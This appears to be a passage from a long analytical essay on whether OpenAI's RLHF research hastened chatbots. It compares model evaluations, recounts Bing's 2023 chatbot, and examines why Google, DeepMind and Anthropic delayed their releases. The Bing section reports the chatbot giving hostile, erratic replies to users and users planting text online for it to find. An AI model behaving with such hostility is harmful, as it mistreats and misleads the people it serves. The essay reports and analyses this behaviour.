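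The best evidence from 2022 on whether human ratings were needed comes from the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned only on its contractors' example answers. It did better than the versions trained on academic datasets but clearly worse than InstructGPT. OpenAI had sold early models of this kind through its API, so they were useful to some customers. However, a business that builds on an API can add its own checks before the public sees an answer.

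Training on ratings without reinforcement learning is the most important case for the dispute over OpenAI's influence. Google and Meta had both collected ratings of their own chatbots' replies, so such ratings would probably have existed even if OpenAI had never worked on RLHF.

### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six OpenAI models on nine kinds of language task, using 21 datasets. Three of the models were built in sequence. OpenAI fine-tuned code-davinci-002, a base model trained on text and code, to make text-davinci-002, then improved that model with PPO to make text-davinci-003.

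The two fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did about equally well on most tasks. Text-davinci-003 was worse at judging whether a movie review is positive. Ye and colleagues contradict themselves about which model was better at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They list text-davinci-003 as the best model when the prompt contains no solved examples, but elsewhere they say it did worse than text-davinci-002.

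One test used reviews of laptops. The model had to judge the reviewer's opinion of one feature, such as the battery. The researchers also used edited reviews to check whether the model was really following the text. In some, the opinion of that feature was reversed, so the right answer changed. In others, the opinions of the other features were reversed, so the right answer stayed the same. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over three prompts:

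| Reviews | 002, no examples | 003, no examples | 002, three examples | 003, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.4 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Opinion of the feature reversed | 56.7 | 47.0 | 56.7 | 59.1 |
| Opinions of other features reversed | 53.0 | 39.6 | 54.0 | 55.6 |

Without solved examples, text-davinci-003, the model trained with RLHF, did slightly worse than text-davinci-002 on ordinary laptop reviews and much worse on edited ones. Restaurant reviews showed the same pattern. When the opinion was reversed, text-davinci-002 scored 68.7% and text-davinci-003 scored 54.6%. Three solved examples closed the gap on laptop reviews, so text-davinci-003 could still do the task. Its scores varied a lot between prompts, so differences of two or three points mean little.

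The researchers tested both models on the same 331 laptop reviews. For larger datasets, they tested text-davinci-002 on only 1,000 examples but text-davinci-003 on the full set, which makes small differences there even harder to interpret.

The base model, code-davinci-002, scored 93.2% on the unedited laptop reviews without any solved examples, higher than either fine-tuned model, though on a sample of only 100. Since a base model makes a poor chatbot but did best on this test, we can't use the test to judge which fine-tuned model would make the better chatbot.

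Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes a model's answers more like a person's without making the model much better at the tasks. Their results support the second part of this conclusion, as well as Christiano's view that RLHF added little to ability. The tests don't address Oliver Habryka's argument about control, because nobody was trying to make the models say something scandalous.

### What John Schulman thought others could have built

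In a May 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman didn't remember which models customers could fine-tune at the time, but he thought an outsider could have made something "decently close" if GPT-3.5 had been among them.

He did not think a single round of training on conversations written by people would have been enough. He said it is hard for a model to fit even very good writing perfectly. Without reinforcement learning (RL), he would have had people edit the model's own answers, trained the model on the edited versions, and repeated the process several times. He said this "looks a bit more like RL" and could have come pretty close to ChatGPT, though it would not have been easy.

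Schulman therefore disagreed with the simplest version of Christiano's claim but agreed with a weaker one. Editing a model's answers is a kind of human feedback, but it doesn't require a reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta had already improved BlenderBot 2 similarly, by retraining it on corrected replies, but Meta didn't have a base model as good as GPT-3.5.

Schulman's claim is an informed guess rather than an experimental result. He had spent much of his career on reinforcement learning, so he had no obvious reason to understate its value. But the outsider he imagines starts with OpenAI's base model, while Google or DeepMind would have had to use its own.

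Schulman also gave Patel a reason to think the training data mattered as much as the algorithm. He said that OpenAI had released another model trained with reinforcement learning shortly before ChatGPT, apparently text-davinci-003, and that it would also have come "decently close" to ChatGPT if put in a chat window. It was good at writing and poetry, but less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and its own limitations. Since OpenAI trained both models with reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference.

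Part of Schulman's explanation was that conversation made the labelers' job clearer. It is hard to say what counts as completing a piece of text "in a nice or helpful way", and he thought this confused both the labelers and the model. But people already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Training on conversations gave the model a more coherent personality, and OpenAI found it much easier to get sensible behavior reliably. A company using only supervised training could also have gotten much of this benefit.

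### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. Within days it was giving users hostile and erratic replies. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* (Mollman, 2023) described the two companies hurrying to reassure the public. The LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* collected examples that its author thought were worse than anything people had tricked ChatGPT into saying, and expressed surprise at how bad the fine-tuning seemed to be.

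Habryka saw Bing as a natural experiment. Another LessWrong user had guessed that Microsoft, in a hurry, had fine-tuned a new OpenAI model on sample conversations and skipped RLHF. If so, Bing showed how well the next best method worked. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

Supervised training could plausibly lead to failures like Bing's. A model trained on good conversations learns to continue good conversations. If it gives one strange reply, that reply becomes part of the text it has to continue. Its training never showed it how to return to normal, so it will probably give more strange replies.

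Suppose that a chatbot has a 1% chance of going wrong on each turn and never recovers. The chance that the conversation is still normal after $n$ turns is:

$$P(\text{normal after } n \text{ turns}) = (1-0.01)^n$$

As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot has a 1% chance of going wrong on each turn and never recovers. The chance that it is still replying normally is 95% after 5 turns, 82% after 20 and 61% after 50. If it instead has a 50% chance of recovering on each later turn, the share of strange replies in a long conversation settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%. An ability to recover can therefore matter more than a low error rate. RLHF can train a model to recover, because the model practices on replies it wrote itself, including bad ones.

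Microsoft's experience fits this pattern. *Building the New Bing* acknowledged that very long chats could confuse the model and produce answers that were less accurate or had an unintended tone. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations, at first to five turns. In the example above, a five-turn limit would keep 95% of conversations normal without further training.

However, reinforcement learning is not the only way to train a model to recover. Robotics researchers had the same problem with machines that learned to drive by imitation. The machines drifted off the road, and their training data didn't show how a human driver would steer back. One standard remedy is a supervised algorithm called DAgger. The machine drives, an expert marks what it should have done at each point, and the researchers add those corrections to the training data. Schulman's suggestion of repeatedly editing the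 model's own answers works in much the same way. The drift is therefore a weakness of training once on other people's good conversations, which supervised training doesn't require.

### Was Bing a fair test?

One commenter replied to Habryka that Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. The commenter concluded that Microsoft had trained its chatbot badly, and that a developer could get much better results by fine-tuning on highly rated data. Google's work on Meena gives this some support, since its researchers had dealt with that chatbot's repetition by adding a simple rule.

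Habryka accepted that poor data might be the whole explanation but remained somewhat skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Bing with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be far worse than ChatGPT's. Microsoft doesn't seem to have tried this. On 1 March 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, wrote on Twitter that its new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models".

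Bing also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to RLHF. It could search the web, so once newspapers and Twitter users had written about Sydney's strange behavior, it could find those descriptions and continue in the same style. Some users deliberately put text online for it to find. Parakhin described another fault: after several rude messages in a row, the model mixed up who had said what and began to predict the user's next message instead of writing its own reply.

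Little is known about Bing's model. According to Microsoft, OpenAI shared a next-generation model in the summer of 2022 that was much more powerful than GPT-3.5. Microsoft connected it to Bing's search index with software that wrote search queries and gave the model the results. After OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of it.

Microsoft's account doesn't explain how anyone fine-tuned the model before the launch. The evidence that RLHF was missing is circumstantial:

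- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the model, described fine-tuning it with OpenAI. She also described simulating thousands of harmful conversations and using the model to classify the results. She did not mention reinforcement learning.
- Parakhin's message of 1 March shows that Microsoft was using RLHF by then. It could mean that RLHF was new to Bing, but it doesn't say so.
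- The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without training it more. OpenAI said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. The extra training may have been RLHF, or more of it, or something else.

Bing's behavior doesn't show that RLHF was missing if GPT-4 could behave this way even after OpenAI's own training, as Schulman's interview with Patel suggests. GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI fine-tuned the first versions with the methods from its instruction-following work, which Schulman called the company's main reinforcement-learning effort. He remembered those versions as very good but unreliable, often making up facts and sometimes producing "pretty unhinged outputs".

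*Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* also raised the possibility that failures like these may be harder to remove from larger and more capable models. If so, Bing is even weaker evidence about 2022, because a supervised chatbot built on GPT-3.5 would have had a weaker base model than Bing's, and its failures might have been easier to control.

Habryka's description of Bing as economically unviable was also too strong. Microsoft limited conversations, kept the chatbot open and improved it. Even if Microsoft had used only supervised training, Bing would count as a usable chatbot, since the company was willing to keep it open. But Microsoft was competing with Google to follow ChatGPT's success, and a company without that pressure might well have withdrawn the chatbot.

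Microsoft also had some warning. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch, although Parakhin said that Microsoft had run versions of it in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year without a single complaint of this kind. The early versions ran on an older Microsoft model, so Sydney's failures can't all have come from GPT-4.

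### Experiments after ChatGPT

LIMA, a 2023 experiment by researchers at Meta and several universities, is the best-known attempt to make a chatbot with very little supervised training. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time.

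These were single requests. In a small test of longer conversations, 45% of LIMA's replies were rated excellent, and adding only 30 conversations to the training data raised this to 76%. That is close to what Christiano had in mind, though text-davinci-003 was a weaker comparison than ChatGPT, and it had a different base model from LIMA.

LIMA did less well on harmful requests. It responded safely to about 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten that were clearly malicious. Thirty prompts are far too few to measure the rare failures that worry companies, though a failure rate of four in ten on malicious prompts would also have worried them. In DeepMind's tests, Sparrow had also done less well against deliberate attacks than on ordinary questions.

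LIMA also used some ratings. For many of its examples, the researchers chose answers that users had voted up on websites such as Stack Exchange. Those votes were free and did not come from OpenAI, so any company could have used them in 2022.

Later experiments are usually hard to apply to 2022 because base models have improved and the web text they train on now includes many conversations with ChatGPT and its competitors. A recent base model may therefore have learned how an AI assistant answers before anyone fine-tunes it. If supervised training works well on such a model, that may be partly because of the RLHF used to train the chatbots in those conversations.

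LIMA mostly avoids both problems. The web pages in LLaMA's training data dated from 2020 or earlier, and its copy of Wikipedia from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. LLaMA performed about as well as Chinchilla, a base model of similar size that DeepMind had finished by March 2022, so DeepMind could probably have built something like LIMA that year if it had known that so few examples would be enough.

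AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project at Stanford University, compared the methods more directly by starting them all from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. In 44% of comparisons, human judges preferred the supervised model's answers to text-davinci-003's. After PPO, the figure was 55%. The researchers also tried further supervised training on the preferred answer from each pair, which is similar to how OpenAI made text-davinci-002. This did no better than ordinary supervised training.

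AlpacaFarm's result is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning improves ordinary answers. But PPO also made the answers much longer, and judges often prefer long answers. The supervised model had also learned from example answers written by text-davinci-003, which was itself trained with RLHF. AlpacaFarm measured how much further PPO could improve such a model, and did not test how well supervised training would have worked if RLHF had never existed.

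Another method from Stanford in 2023, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, training makes this quantity small:

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(b\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)}\right)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer that people preferred, and $b$ is the one they rejected.
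- $\pi_\phi$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ gives its probability under the starting model.
- $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the starting model, as in RLHF, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

DPO's loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which uses only good answers, DPO also uses bad ones, so it has one of the advantages that Habryka attributed to RLHF.

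In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington compared DPO with PPO under the same conditions. PPO outperformed DPO by at most 1.2% on general tasks and 2.5% on mathematics, while better comparison data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Once a developer has good comparisons, reinforcement learning may add little. But DPO's inventors derived its formula from the objective that RLHF uses. Without earlier RLHF research, a company in 2022 would probably not have had this alternative.

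## Why Google, DeepMind and Anthropic did not release their chatbots first

By the autumn of 2022, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic all had working chatbots that the general public could not use. Better training could have removed the obstacle if they held back because these chatbots misbehaved, but OpenAI's RLHF research mattered less to them if they had other reasons, such as the risk to a profitable search engine. Most explanations date from after ChatGPT's success, when everyone involved had a reason to present old decisions in a good light. The few statements from before 30 November 2022 therefore deserve extra weight.

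### Google's refusals, 2020 to 2022

The most detailed history is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, which Fox Business also published as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. In 2020, the team behind Meena wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until that year, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had announced those principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the US military. A Google spokesman told the Journal only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and the company had held it back for various reasons.

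Some employees had in mind the failure of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Adolf Hitler.

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who worked on Meena and its successor LaMDA, asked Google to give outside researchers access to their chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. More than 500 million people a month used Assistant for simple tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives never approved a public demo. 9to5Google argued in *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* that Assistant suited LaMDA better than search did, because people expect more accuracy from search. If so, the fear of giving wrong answers in search can't be the only reason Google didn't release LaMDA.

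Language models had also become controversial at Google. In late 2020, Timnit Gebru left after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. She said Google fired her, which Google denied. In May 2021, the company promised to double its AI ethics group. A week later, Sundar Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference with two recorded conversations, in which it played Pluto and a paper airplane. Two vice presidents wrote at the time that Google's "highest priority" with such technologies was to minimize risks like misuse. This is one of the few explanations on record from before ChatGPT.

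Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, according to people who spoke to the Journal, but he did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 to start Character.AI. In a video from January 2023, Shazeer said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup", but he did not explain what had stopped Google.

Google may have come close to a wider release in 2022. The evidence comes from Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired that July after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. He told the Journal that Google considered releasing a version at its conference in May 2022 but decided against it when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. But he told Futurism that Google was on the verge of releasing something that autumn and dropped it partly because of safety concerns he had raised. He no longer worked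 at Google by then, so he could not have witnessed that decision.

In May 2022, Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying LaMDA, which it opened to small groups in August. Users could try a few narrow activities, including a conversation that LaMDA tried to keep on the subject of dogs. This limited the harm a bad reply could do, but it also kept users from finding out how well LaMDA could draft letters or fix code. Test Kitchen attracted little interest, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*. That is weak evidence about demand for a general chatbot, since Google hadn't offered one.

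Google also let several authors try Wordcraft, a writing tool based on LaMDA. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that the novelist Robin Sloan found it of little use. The technology impressed him enough to raise his expectations, then disappointed him in "a thousand little ways". He had much the same opinion of ChatGPT as a literary assistant, although millions of people used it.

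Four weeks before ChatGPT's release, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that Google did not want people to be able to "produce stuff en masse without any controls" at this stage. He did not think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way.

Ghahramani could not have adjusted this answer to fit ChatGPT's success. He was talking about control, which Oliver Habryka considers RLHF's main contribution. But Ghahramani's phrase "en masse" suggests that he was worried at least partly about what users would do with the output. A chatbot that never insults anyone can still write spam or propaganda when a user asks for it.

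### How people at Google explained it later

In October 2023, Nemade gave Kantrowitz a second explanation, reported in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*: the main obstacles were the fear of bad publicity and the memory of Tay. He thought Google's leaders always had public relations in mind, while OpenAI mostly didn't care about it and fixed problems together with its users. He was convinced that Google would not have released its chatbot without pressure from OpenAI. His two explanations are compatible, because a company that fears bad publicity will probably apply its safety principles strictly.

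According to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, Mustafa Suleyman said that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would "undermine our search business". The other half thought it was the future of search. The skeptics he describes objected on grounds of both safety and money, so even someone who heard them might not know which concern mattered more.

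Pichai's explanation became more definite over time. In March 2023, the hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork asked him how much of Bard's delay was about safety and how much was about the product. "It's tough to say," he answered, adding that a successful product depends on many factors (*Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, 2023). He also said that Google had perhaps paid more attention to where these models go wrong, while users saw their potential. He didn't think OpenAI had been reckless.

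By April 2026, Pichai had a clearer answer. He said in an interview that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic at a level" and that years of measuring search quality had given Google a higher bar for release, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising. He also said in the interview that the system had not had enough RLHF. Pichai may understand the decision better now, but it is also more comfortable to say that the system needed more of a known technique than to say that Google misjudged what people wanted. His memory of the period is imperfect too, since he placed ChatGPT's release in the week of Thanksgiving, and it came six days after the holiday.

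Pichai's main complaint was toxicity, but Jeff Dean emphasized factual errors. Mint quotes Dean as saying that, for search, "you want to get the right answer 100% of the time" and that Google's models "were not near that bar". Singh reports that Dean also mentioned safety problems. The difference in emphasis matters because RLHF is much better at reducing toxic replies than at making a chatbot accurate.

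### DeepMind's Sparrow and LMChat

DeepMind had already trained a chatbot, Sparrow, with RLHF but did not release it. In January 2023, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told TIME that the company might open Sparrow to a private beta (a trial for invited users) that year. He first wanted to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. Sparrow could already show its evidence in a basic form, so DeepMind was presumably improving this feature. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT* doubted that many people had heard of Sparrow before the interview.

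Hassabis also seems to have thought there was no hurry. He told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that Google and DeepMind were working on similar systems but had not released them for testing, and that he had not expected ChatGPT to go viral. At a later industry conference, according to ChannelNews' *MWC*, he said that Google had not anticipated that OpenAI would release ChatGPT so early, without first fixing its defects. If Google and DeepMind assumed that everyone else would wait for a reliable product, they would have seen no disadvantage in waiting too.

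Thibault Sottiaux worked at DeepMind for six years and now leads engineering for OpenAI's programming tool Codex. On 2 August 2026, he wrote on X that DeepMind had built a product similar to ChatGPT a year before ChatGPT came out, according to *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. DeepMind called it LMChat and later changed the code name. Sottiaux wrote that Google held it back because it might compete with search, and that DeepMind was not allowed to release anything that could disrupt Google's existing business.

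There is some independent evidence that such a project existed. Omar Rivasplata, a machine-learning researcher who worked at DeepMind for three years, spent his last six months there with a team trying to build a conversational model "just like ChatGPT", according to the University of Manchester's *Power in the people's hands*. He said what surprised him about ChatGPT was that it came from another company. His account doesn't name the project, so it may not have been LMChat.

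Little is known about how DeepMind trained LMChat. About a year before ChatGPT, DeepMind described a version of Gopher prompted to act as an assistant, and LMChat may have grown out of that work. If so, the first version of LMChat probably had no RLHF, but this is a guess based only on the dates.

Sottiaux's most important claim is that a rule barred DeepMind from releasing anything that threatened Google's business. If so, no improvement in training would have led to the release of Sparrow or LMChat. But the claim rests on his recollection almost five years later, and he works for Google's main competitor. IT之家 describes his work at DeepMind as infrastructure and machine-learning engineering, so he may have heard the reason secondhand. Mint also reports that Google feared LMChat would reduce the use of search, but it doesn't attribute this to Dean, and its article appeared after Sottiaux's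 post. Hassabis's talk of a private beta doesn't show whether the rule existed, because Google had changed course by January 2023.

### Weighing the reasons

Each of these people had a different view of the decision and something to gain from how they described it:

| Person | When they spoke | What they could know firsthand | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoubin Ghahramani | November 2022 | Google's research policy shortly before ChatGPT | Spoke for Google |
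| Noam Shazeer | January 2023 | LaMDA's development until late 2021 | Ran a competing start-up |
| Gaurav Nemade | 2023 | The first refusals, until 2020 | His team had wanted to release the chatbot |
| Blake Lemoine | 2023 | Safety work on LaMDA until mid-2022 | His story gives his own warnings a large role |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 2025 | Internal arguments, until he left some months before ChatGPT | Runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor |
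| Sundar Pichai | 2023 and 2026 | Everything, as chief executive | Was defending his own decision |
| Jeff Dean | 2026 | Everything, as head of Google's AI division | Shared responsibility, but was about to leave Google |
| Thibault Sottiaux | 2026 | Engineering work at DeepMind | Works for OpenAI |

Safety and reputation are the best-supported explanations. Google's executives cited safety both before and after ChatGPT's release, and two former employees who had wanted a release, Nemade and Suleyman, agree that safety concerns were raised. Nemade's point about publicity is believable partly because it doesn't flatter anyone at Google. It also fits Yann LeCun's remark in January 2023 that Google and Meta had a lot to lose from systems that make things up.

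The threat to search revenue is harder to judge, because a chatbot could hurt Google's search business whether it worked badly or well. Wrong answers, which the technology analyst Dexter Thillien told O'Brien are a problem for a search engine, could damage people's trust in Google's answers. If the chatbot answered questions well enough, people could stop looking at search results and the advertisements beside them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising.

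Current and former employees told the Journal that executives worried public demos could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising. Suleyman and Sottiaux both say that people at Google feared losing search business to a chatbot. None of Google's leaders gives this as a reason for the delay, but they would be unlikely to admit it, especially while the company was defending itself in an antitrust case. It's plausible that the threat to search slowed Google without ever being the official reason for refusing a release.

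Google's leaders also underestimated the product, as Dean admitted. They held LaMDA to the standard of search, but someone who wants help with a letter doesn't need the right answer every time. Google may have rejected LaMDA for failing at a task most users would not have wanted it for.

### Whether RLHF would have changed Google's decision

RLHF would probably have reduced the toxic replies that Pichai complained about, and with them the risk of another Tay. It would have done much less to answer Dean's objection, since it had hardly improved Sparrow's factual answers beyond what supervised fine-tuning achieved. It would have added to any worry at Google about search revenue, because a better chatbot would have been a bigger threat.

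Meta opened BlenderBot 3 and Galactica to the public without RLHF, while DeepMind and Anthropic had chatbots trained with RLHF and kept them private. This also counts against the idea that RLHF made a release possible. How much a company had to lose and how much it worried about safety seem to predict its decision better than its training method does.

Google's behavior after ChatGPT's release supports the same conclusion. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to give up their usual caution. The company's whole agenda had changed in nine days. Google could not have retrained its chatbot and tested the result in that time, so something other than an improved chatbot must have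 led to the decision to launch.

Google more or less confirmed this. It told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if Bard wasn't perfect. The same thing happened at other companies. After interviewing more than 80 executives and researchers, the New York Times reported in December 2023 that fears of rogue chatbots and of "economic and legal mayhem" had slowed the technology companies, and that these fears mattered less once ChatGPT was out (reproduced in New Savanna, 2023).

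Google's earlier worries may have been sincere despite this reversal. The public learned from ChatGPT that chatbots make mistakes, so the second company to launch one took a smaller risk than the first. OpenAI's success also meant that Google had much more to lose by waiting. Both changes came from a competitor's release, and Google could not have produced them by training LaMDA differently.

Better control over LaMDA's replies would therefore probably not have persuaded Google to release a general chatbot in 2022. It might have led to something smaller, such as a less restricted Test Kitchen or a version of LaMDA in Assistant. Habryka could answer that Pichai, who knew more about the decision than anyone else quoted here, blames a lack of RLHF, but Pichai did not mention RLHF when the question came up in 2023.

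### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had no search engine to protect and little reputation to lose. Its earliest explanation for holding back its chatbot, Claude, is in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in "the spring of 2022" and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

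Other accounts give different dates for this first version, ranging from March to the summer of 2022. A 2026 Reuters report carried by Inside Retail dates it to "early 2022", and TIME's 2024 profile of Anthropic dates it to the summer. Anthropic kept retraining its assistant, so it had no single completion date, and these accounts probably refer to different stages of the work. Anthropic could have had a usable version in March and one it seriously considered releasing in the summer. By any of these accounts, it had Claude at least three months before ChatGPT was released.

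Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic held Claude back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reports. Once OpenAI released ChatGPT, he said, the race had started anyway, and Anthropic felt free to follow. He thought the wait had probably given the world a few extra months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

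Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, so it benefits from the story that it gave up a fortune for safety. Nobody can check how much it gave up. Anthropic was a small start-up in 2022, and it might have struggled to attract millions of people to a free chatbot or to run one at that scale.

Anthropic's 2023 post supports the main point. In it, the company attributed its decision to delay release to the needs of safety research. It did not mention an arms race in that passage, but warned elsewhere in the post that rapid progress could "trigger competitive races". Waiting until the gap to public models had narrowed also makes most sense if Anthropic did not want to advance the frontier itself. However, it had described its RLHF method in detail in April 2022, so it was withholding the product but not the technique.

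Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that had good results from RLHF but chose not to release its chatbot first. It was concerned that releasing Claude could start a race, and better training increased that risk by making Claude more impressive.

### Reports that OpenAI was afraid of coming second

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, said in 2025 that friends and family had used an early version of Claude before its public release. Several journalists have since reported that rumors of a competing chatbot led OpenAI to hurry.

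In February 2023, the New York Times was the first to report why OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Willison's summary in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, OpenAI mainly wanted to keep other companies from upstaging it, and ChatGPT's success came as a surprise. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) connects the hurried release to rumors about Anthropic in particular.

A Reuters report from June 2026, published in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, gives the most detail. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant" and that OpenAI had considered launching a chat-based assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. John Schulman was reportedly building a chat interface separately. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman heard rumors about Anthropic's project and told his staff to finish a chatbot as fast as they could. One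 of the four said the staff suddenly had two weeks to ship it.

These three reports may not be independent, since they rely at least partly on unnamed insiders who could have talked to more than one journalist. Schulman didn't respond to Reuters. The story fits OpenAI's release of a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 had finished its initial training in August. But OpenAI said in its announcement that it wanted feedback from users, which would also explain why it released an older model first. It could easily have had both motives.

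If the reports are right, OpenAI's lead is harder to measure. Habryka argues from the fact that no other company had released a comparable chatbot by 30 November 2022, but OpenAI seems to have chosen that date partly because another company's chatbot was ready too. If Anthropic had kept its project completely secret, ChatGPT might have come out the following March, and people would now be judging OpenAI's competitors against a later date and a stronger model.

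The reports also make it harder to judge what would have happened without OpenAI's RLHF research. Anthropic's assistant came from people who had done some of that research at OpenAI. Without it, OpenAI would have lacked a method for training ChatGPT, but it might also have lacked the competitor that reportedly made it hurry. Other companies might have acted on a different schedule too.

Amodei's estimate that Anthropic's restraint gained the world a few months also looks less certain. Anthropic did delay the race by keeping Claude private through the summer and autumn, but according to Reuters, a rumor about Claude was enough to start it. Nothing in Anthropic's public explanations indicates that it planned to launch Claude that November, so OpenAI may have rushed to beat a release that Anthropic was not planning.

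## How much sooner chatbots came

The size of the delay depends on what one imagines removing from history. At least three different counterfactuals come up in the dispute:

- **OpenAI does no RLHF research.** Its researchers work on other things from 2017 onward, and anyone else is free to develop the method.
- **Nobody has RLHF.** Every laboratory can still write example answers, collect ratings and rerank replies, but none trains a language model by reinforcement learning against a reward model.
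- **OpenAI does not release ChatGPT.** It has the same models and methods, but doesn't put one in a free chat window in November 2022.

If OpenAI had built its models but not released them, the technology would already exist, and the delay would last only until some company opened a chatbot to the public. If OpenAI had done no RLHF research, the delay would last until someone else developed the method or built a chatbot without it. If nobody had RLHF, the delay would last until someone built a chatbot without it.

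Most people in the LessWrong discussion cared about powerful AI, meaning systems capable enough to transform society. Their estimates are about how much sooner that would arrive, which is a different question from how much sooner chatbots came. Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang". People would underestimate AI for longer, which would slow progress for a while, and then progress would speed up abruptly once they noticed their mistake. He thought the speedup would cancel most of the delay.

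Suppose the first good chatbot comes six months late. Investors then see a better model than they would have seen earlier, and they spend faster to catch up. If the extra spending makes up five of the six months, powerful AI comes only one month late.

### How far behind other companies' models were

Stanford University researchers published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) about two weeks before ChatGPT's release. The paper compared 30 models from 12 organizations using the same tests and prompts, which helps to estimate the technical part of the gap. Until then, published results for the average model covered only 18% of the benchmark's 16 core tests, and the original papers on Google's T5 and Anthropic's model had no test in common.

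The researchers ranked models by how often each beat another model on the same test. These are some of the positions for accuracy:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | First, winning over 90% of comparisons |
| TNLG v2 | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Second |
| Anthropic-LM | Anthropic | 52 billion | Third |
| Cohere xlarge | Cohere | 52 billion | Top five |
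| OPT | Meta | 175 billion | Top ten |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | Near the bottom of the top ten |
| T0++ | BigScience | 11 billion | Below the top ten |

The ranking understates OpenAI's lead. On questions that invite common misconceptions, text-davinci-002 scored 62.0% and Anthropic's model came second with 36.2%. On grade-school math problems, text-davinci-002 scored 35.0%, and no other company's model scored above 16%.

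Much of the lead in math came from the base model, code-davinci-002, which scored 52.1% on the same problems. This supports Christiano's view that other companies' main weakness was their base models. Text-davinci-002 also ranked first without being trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison was published too early to include text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT.

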